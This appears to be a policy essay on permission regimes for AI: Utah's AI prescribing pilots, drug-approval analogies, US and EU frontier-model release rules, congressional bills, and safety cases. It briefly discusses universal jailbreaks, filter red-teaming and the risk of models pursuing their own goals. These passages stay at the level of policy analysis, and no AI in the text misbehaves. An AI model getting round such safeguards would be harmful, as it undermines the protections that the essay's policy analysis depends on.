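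The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter terms. At first, two independent physicians approve each prescription. A company can apply to advance only after physicians have agreed with its AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", a rule that blocks patients such as pregnant women. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full human review. These terms set rules for widening and narrowing the AI's autonomy, which Doctronic's original agreement left vague.

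### What a clean sample can reveal

If the AI makes a harmful mistake in a share *r* of cases, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* cases contain none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 100 cases and a 3% error rate, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a review of those cases would find at least one mistake about 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a review of *n* cases has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake when the error rate is 3 ÷ *n*.

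| Cases reviewed | Error rate they would reveal 95% of the time | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 3.0% | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 (Nolla, by the 500th patient) | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% | 71% |

If one Nolla patient in 1,000 gets a harmful prescription, the first 500 cases will probably show no harm. Physicians would have to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one such mistake, assuming they recognise it. That error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a wasted month. But Doctronic's original list included blood thinners, for which one harmful renewal in 1,000 could be far too many.

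Sampling is even weaker. Suppose Nolla's AI eventually writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them harmful, and physicians check 10%, the minimum under the state's terms. They would have a one in ten chance of checking the harmful one each month, so on average they would take ten months to find the first, and the whole pilot lasts only a year. Complaints from patients and pharmacists would probably expose the fault sooner.

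The reliability of a pass mark also depends on the number of cases. If physicians really agree with an AI 92% of the time, it will still score 95% or better in about 18% of trials with 100 cases, but in fewer than 1% of trials with 500. Utah should therefore replace "hundreds of cases" in its rule with a specific number.

Results from one task may not carry over to another. Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months of the pilot. That rate would fail the 95% test. But the sample was small, and a disagreement is not necessarily dangerous. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation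 Agreement*, none of the disagreements Doctronic had reported after about three months ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk".

But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the team overseeing its pilot. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may also accept it too readily. It would be better to have outside physicians decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer, which would also show how often two doctors disagree.

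### Who would stop a pilot?

The AI policy office can end an agreement at any time, for any reason, but it may not want to. It has a duty to foster innovation as well as to protect the public, and it would be ending a pilot that it had approved.

The state's medical board has more motive to stop the pilot but less power to do so. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department replied the next day that Doctronic had to show safety in the first phase before entering the second. Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that in July the board still wanted the pilot halted. The board isn't neutral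 either, since AI that renews prescriptions could take paid work from doctors.

The state did tighten the pilot. Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. With about 190 drugs on its list, that is fewer than two per drug on average, so the AI could have advanced without anyone checking how it handled most of them. Now each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval. The office also removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

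The programme as a whole has grown faster. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by October, Utah had approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review. A state can stage each pilot carefully and still expand the programme before the first pilot has shown any benefit.

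### Drugs approved on early evidence

Accelerated drug approval has a much longer record. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases because they improve an early sign, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. It is already selling the drug by then, so it has less reason to hurry and may lose the market if the trial fails.

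Many confirmatory trials run late. The US health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 of 278 applications granted accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104 applications, 35 had trials that were past their planned completion dates.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 uses and no such benefit for 19. The other seven had no result yet. Ten approvals were withdrawn, and the FDA converted 29 into regular approvals. At least nine uses therefore became permanent without proof that patients live longer or better,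 often on evidence that the drug slowed tumour growth.

Withdrawal happens in more than a fifth of cases, but it can be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a large trial found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company fought it, and the approval ended only in 2023. In practice, the agency bore the burden for the four years after the trial.

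Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and must set the trial's conditions by the time of approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a quicker procedure. It first used that procedure against the cancer drug Pepaxto, taking about seven months from proposal to decision. That was an easy case because the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

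For AI, the most useful of these changes is to start the next test before granting permission. If Nolla had to arrange the outside review of its second stage before leaving the first, it couldn't use the wider permission while delaying the evidence.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

AI devices raise a different problem because the product changes. The same 2022 law let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

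Suppose a company plans to retrain its scan-reading program on images from more hospitals. Its plan could require the new version to find at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms, on scans that weren't used to train either. Setting the standard in advance would prevent the company from choosing a flattering one after it saw the results. But the company would usually judge for itself whether the new version had passed, as most providers will under the EU's AI Act. If it reuses the same test scans for every update, the program may also end up doing well on those scans and worse on real patients. The FDA could reduce both risks by having someone else hold the test scans.

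### Sandboxes and silent agencies

Utah's programme is a regulatory sandbox, and the EU's AI Act also provides for these. A company there agrees on a testing plan with a national authority, which can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end it receives a report that it can use to help show compliance, though the burden of showing it stays with the company.

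The British medicines regulator's AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, helps companies work out how to prove that AI medical devices are safe, but it doesn't waive the rules. In October 2025 the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which regulators could temporarily relax some rules for supervised tests.

A state sandbox can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its app is a medical device that needed FDA review first. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

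Under the bill, a company would apply to the White House science office, which would send the request to the agencies whose rules are involved. If an agency didn't answer within 90 days, the science office would treat it as having no objection. This form of deemed approval would put the burden on the agencies. In Utah, by contrast, the regulating agency has to sign, so a request fails if the agency doesn't respond.

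The first human trial of a drug can also go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond, but a federal waiver could affect far more people, many of whom wouldn't know about it. Deemed approval would be easier to defend if the bill allowed it only for a small first stage and required a signed decision for anything larger.

### Expiry dates

Critics of staged permission object that officials rarely take back what they have granted, because users come to depend on the product, the company has income to defend, and the official who approved it has to admit a mistake. But officials do sometimes withdraw permission, as they did with Makena and some of the cancer drugs, though often late and after a fight.

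An expiry date addresses much of this objection by changing what happens if nobody acts. A drug with accelerated approval stays on sale until the FDA removes it. In Utah, a pilot ends after 12 months unless the company asks for more time and the office agrees. The office may grant two one-year extensions, after which the ordinary rules apply in full. The burden thus moves back to the company, which must justify continuing, while the office needs no reason to let the pilot lapse. If the company wants to continue after three years, lawmakers or the regulating agency must change the rule, which is a more public decision than another extension.

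Expiry dates don't help much if renewal becomes routine. In the European Union, conditional approval of a drug lasts one year at a time. Translarna, a drug for a severe muscle disease, received it in 2014, and the EU ended it only in 2025, after concluding that further studies had not confirmed the benefit. Patients' families campaigned to keep the drug, which made the decision hard despite the annual expiry date. A renewal rule therefore needs to specify what evidence the company must provide, and let the permission lapse if the company doesn't provide it.

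A strict expiry date can also take away something that works. If the benefits office forgets to renew a good chatbot, the backlog returns and people wait longer for rent money. The office could avoid this by letting the chatbot keep its current share of claims, but no more, for one extra month. The length of the term should depend on how fast the product changes and how soon its faults would appear. Six months is probably enough to learn whether a chatbot misplaces urgent claims. The SANDBOX Act's limit of ten years would outlast many generations of AI.

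## Does a frontier model need permission before release today?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that makes developers get permission before they release a frontier model. Yet in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both got a nod from US officials before widely releasing their most powerful models. (In China, regulators already withhold approval from public chatbots until a company satisfies them.)

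### The voluntary review

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety test results with the government, but they didn't need the government's approval to release a model. President Trump scrapped that requirement, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. By early 2026 the Commerce Department was relying on agreements in which developers let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release.

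In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with breakthrough cybersecurity abilities that could help people protect computer systems or break into them. No statute required Anthropic to get approval before releasing it, so officials who wanted to stop a release would have needed to find a legal ground.

White House staff then drafted an order setting up a voluntary review of such models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony in May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a worry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down.

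The leaked draft had a 90-day review window before release, which is a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent three-month span in which developers had released six models. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the delay was worth accepting. They argued that without an order, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that varied by case.

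Events over the next two months gave some support to both sides. The review became hard to refuse, as Sacks had feared, but mainly because officials used a power they already had. Abandoning the order for good therefore wouldn't have prevented this.

Trump signed a new version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release can come later still. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing,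 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This is formally weaker than deemed approval, because developers don't have to file anything and officials gain no power to object. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The choice of test creates another gap, because a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons might not be covered.

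### Export controls and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Export controls restrict the supply of goods and technology to foreigners, and it is hard to keep foreigners from using a model that is open to anyone online.

According to Axios, the controls followed a warning from Amazon about jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Officials and the industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify action, and one source told Axios that a common standard might have made the controls unnecessary. The controls put the burden on Anthropic, which had to satisfy officials before the public could use the models again, with no published standard to meet.

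The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. The actions contradict the order's spirit more than its wording. The clause about licensing limits only what that one part of the order authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls, and a third prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court. Developers therefore cannot rely on the order to protect them from a licensing requirement.

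OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, gave a small group of partners a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after telling the government who they were. The company said of the government, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, so the public waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

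The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, and the administration describes the review as voluntary. Altman called it "a very productive process". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a "de facto licensing system", because officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can have a model.

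The two descriptions are compatible, because the first is about OpenAI's legal duties and the second is about what it could safely do. OpenAI could lawfully have gone ahead with the open launch, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's models away from the public and had to expect that the same could happen to GPT-5.6. The critics' best evidence is OpenAI's own statement that it limited the launch at the government's request. For those 12 days, GPT-5.6 was in the same position as a product under an approval-first rule, because it stayed off the open market until officials were satisfied.

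It is harder to tell how routine this has become. ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because a company that agrees to wait doesn't have to announce it. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach.

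The arrangement also lacks a recorded reason, so other developers can't learn from the case what they would need to show. (Whether a president could abuse such a power is a question for the debate over licensing.)

### The August framework and the September accord

Under the June order, agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary review. An official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not released the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent only one critic's view.

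A secret framework may still help companies that have seen it, because they can prepare the right evidence in advance. It is much less useful to a start-up that hasn't seen it, or to a member of the public who wants to know what "safe enough" means.

In September six companies signed an accord with the White House on the safety of what Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine). In October the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

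The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those the force had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

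Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the published commitments makes a release depend on the result of an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next day without breaking its pledge. The accord commits companies to producing some evidence, but officials would still need another power or the company's cooperation to stop a release.

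| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the developer release? | Who had to justify their position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos | Yes | Officials, if they wanted to stop it |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Yes, with or without a review | Officials, as before |
| 12 June | Export controls on Mythos and Fable | No | Anthropic |
| 26 June to 8 July | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Yes in law, but OpenAI waited | OpenAI, in practice |
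| August | Unpublished framework | Yes in law | Unknown |
| September to December | Accord and its deadlines | Yes in law | Companies, to their own auditors and boards |

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let a developer release a frontier model without waiting for approval, as long as it publishes its safety plans. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

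California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then turned to SB 53. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* called the bill a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement" for the largest AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift in other states, where lawmakers moved from liability towards requiring companies to publish how they assess and reduce risks.

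Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of the model's release. It must also protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

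Suppose a developer in California tests a new model and finds that it gives some help to people planning a cyberattack. The developer can describe the result, explain why it thinks its safeguards are good enough, and release the model the same day without state approval. The state can step in if the developer lies or breaks its own framework, because SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding. The law holds a company to any promise to withhold a dangerous model, but it also gives the company a reason to promise very little.

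Publication does help other people justify their objections. Journalists and rival engineers can compare the report with the model's behaviour, but usually only after the model is released. Incident reports come later still. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count some events as critical incidents only if they cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property.

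California may soon go further. In November, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended letting the state issue emergency shutdown orders and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working with the legislature on the proposals in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers could still release models without permission, but the state could stop them afterwards if it found that a catastrophe was imminent.

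### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable of large-scale harm across the EU, must also evaluate the model, try to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

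A rebuttable presumption determines which models fall into the stricter group. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A cluster of chips doing a billion billion operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter group, but then the Commission has to justify the decision.

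This presumption determines how much work the provider must do, but the provider can release the model without waiting for the Commission to accept its evaluation or safeguards. After release, the Commission can demand information, fine the provider and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The coming rule for hiring tools is stricter in one respect, because it will require a conformity assessment before sale.

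The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but officials can use it early. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins, while nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. A fixed threshold becomes less reliable over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A model just below 10²⁵ operations today can be more capable than one above that threshold was in 2023. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, uses the same figure.

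Despite the different thresholds, the American states and the European Union have made similar choices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The EU goes further by requiring providers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. A company that released a powerful model without testing it would therefore break EU law, but it would answer to the Commission only after the release.

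### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed rules ranging from publish-and-proceed to an outright ban. Hashim and colleagues compare the three most developed bills on frontier models: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

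Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three with a full licensing system, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would verify the developers' work. How strict the system would be in practice depends on how strong the evidence must be and what happens if the regulator doesn't respond.

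The FRONTIER Act starts from the opposite default. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains who would have had to prove what. Large developers would have had to publish a framework, pass a yearly audit and report on each new model by the time they released it. The very largest would also have had to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The threshold formula for release makes the same comparison, but under the bill an unfavourable judgment alone would not have blocked a model's release. If the organisation thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

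The Secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and the developer could then go to court. Expiry would disadvantage the regulator, whereas in Utah's pilots it disadvantages the company.

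The July version would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it harder to repeat the June export controls, though officials might have justified them on other grounds. A law can therefore give the government a new power to block models yet leave it with less control than it has now. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) similarly argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

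In November, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. The first version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

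The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, falls between the other two on who decides but would require more of developers than either. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would thus need grounds to stop a model that met the standards. Maloy, the draft's only Republican backer, wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

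The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which follows Shavell's advice to combine rules with lawsuits. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. No release rule can do this, because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most far-reaching proposal, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. Such a ban would not necessarily affect the release of today's frontier models, so most of the argument would be about how to define superintelligence. Instead of trying to show that its model is safe, as it would under the MONITOR Act, a developer would try to show that the model isn't superintelligent,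 and would have a reason to avoid tests that might suggest it is.

| Bill | What happens by default | What the developer must show | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The model stays unreleased | Enough to win approval | – |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test the model before release | That the model meets federal safety standards | That the model is unacceptably dangerous, to block it |
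| FRONTIER Act | The developer releases the model | That it has a framework and follows it | Imminent catastrophic risk, to suspend the model (July version) |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence stays forbidden | – | – |

Other members of Congress have proposed combining these rules. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update) describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before sale. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If that draft replaced state laws with a blocking power that officials seldom used, developers could have less to justify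 than they do now in California.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, senators expected no movement on the three AI bills then before them, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, government evaluators might not begin testing models until the summer of 2028.

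## What would show that a frontier model is safe enough to release?

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to persuade a regulator before releasing an advanced model. Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases for this purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

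### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case is that a system is safe for a particular use under particular conditions. The evidence is things like test results and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 biology questions wrong. That score supports the claim that the model can't help a terrorist only if the questions resemble what a terrorist would need to know.

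*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the arguments developers typically use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous skill. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the skill, and in an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Inability is usually the simplest to argue, but the argument stops working as models improve.

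### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that can answer detailed questions about biology. The developer could claim that the release will not make people with basic scientific training significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. This claim roughly follows a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The developer would need a separate claim about well-funded expert teams.

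To argue that the model can't help novices do dangerous laboratory work, the developer could give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then have both attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills. It should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals can hide what the model can do. If the trial is large and the two groups do equally well, the developer has good evidence that the model adds little to what a search engine provides.

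If the model does help, the developer needs a control argument. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one for Claude Opus 4. Experts had told the company that AI could contribute to such weapons mostly by helping with long, difficult processes, so a user would have to consult the model repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request. It used other language models to filter questions and answers, and paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters.

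A control argument of this kind might contain four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A novice would need the model's help many times | Interviews with biosecurity experts | A route that takes only a few answers |
| The filters block most of that help | Attacks by hired testers | A universal jailbreak |
| The company finds and repairs gaps quickly | Records of past repairs | An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret |
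| Nobody can run the model without the filters | A security audit | Theft of the model's weights |

The first claim makes the second easier to defend. If a novice needs 50 answers and the filters miss 90% of harmful requests, all 50 requests will get through only about one time in 200. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a universal jailbreak could let all 50 through. A novice can also rephrase a blocked request, although each attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

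All four claims have to be true, so the whole case is weaker than any one of them. If each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. A reviewer who checked each piece of evidence separately could easily miss this, which is a good reason to write the argument down.

### Ruling a risk in and ruling it out

Suppose 5 of 20 novices with the model complete a laboratory task, compared with 3 of 20 without it. The difference could easily be luck, but we could also easily see the same result if the model doubled a novice's chances, so the developer hasn't shown that the model is either dangerous or safe. It can therefore release the model if the government has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety.

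Two companies faced this kind of uncertainty in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model on some weapons-related tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out" that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards because its results had not come close to the threshold.

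In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could. OpenAI added safeguards, including a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI staff member said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such measures. OpenAI later used the same reasoning for GPT-5.

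Both companies took on the burden of persuasion only on safeguards, and neither treated its doubts as a reason to withhold the model. That makes sense if the safeguards work and cost little. Suppose leaving them off would save $10 million if they are unnecessary and cause $10 billion of harm if they are needed. By the threshold formula for release, the company should leave them off only if it is more than 99.9% sure they are unnecessary.

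*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, recommends OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers. The decision is a good model for safeguards that take little time or money, but it offers no guidance for a company whose only adequate safeguard is to delay the release for a year.

More testing did not settle Anthropic's doubts. In February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

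Anthropic found that this uncertainty was enough to justify its own precautions but was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the Commerce Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model for long, and results like these would not have met that requirement.

### What Anthropic must show now

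Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic also had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before replacing the policy, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

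Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

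The new policy still describes a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is low, but mostly as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model until it has such an argument only if the company is clearly ahead of competitors in building AI that can automate AI research. If all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments of their own, it promises to match their safety or delay. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

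Anthropic has therefore kept a burden of production, since it must still put its evidence and reasons on record. But it has dropped most of its burden of persuasion, because it no longer has to stop if its case is weak.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that it can't control the total risk alone. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Some safeguards it expected to need may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable governments is "currently not possible". The old policy also gave the company a motive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced a pause.

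In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report will attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing such reports. Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. It must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report.

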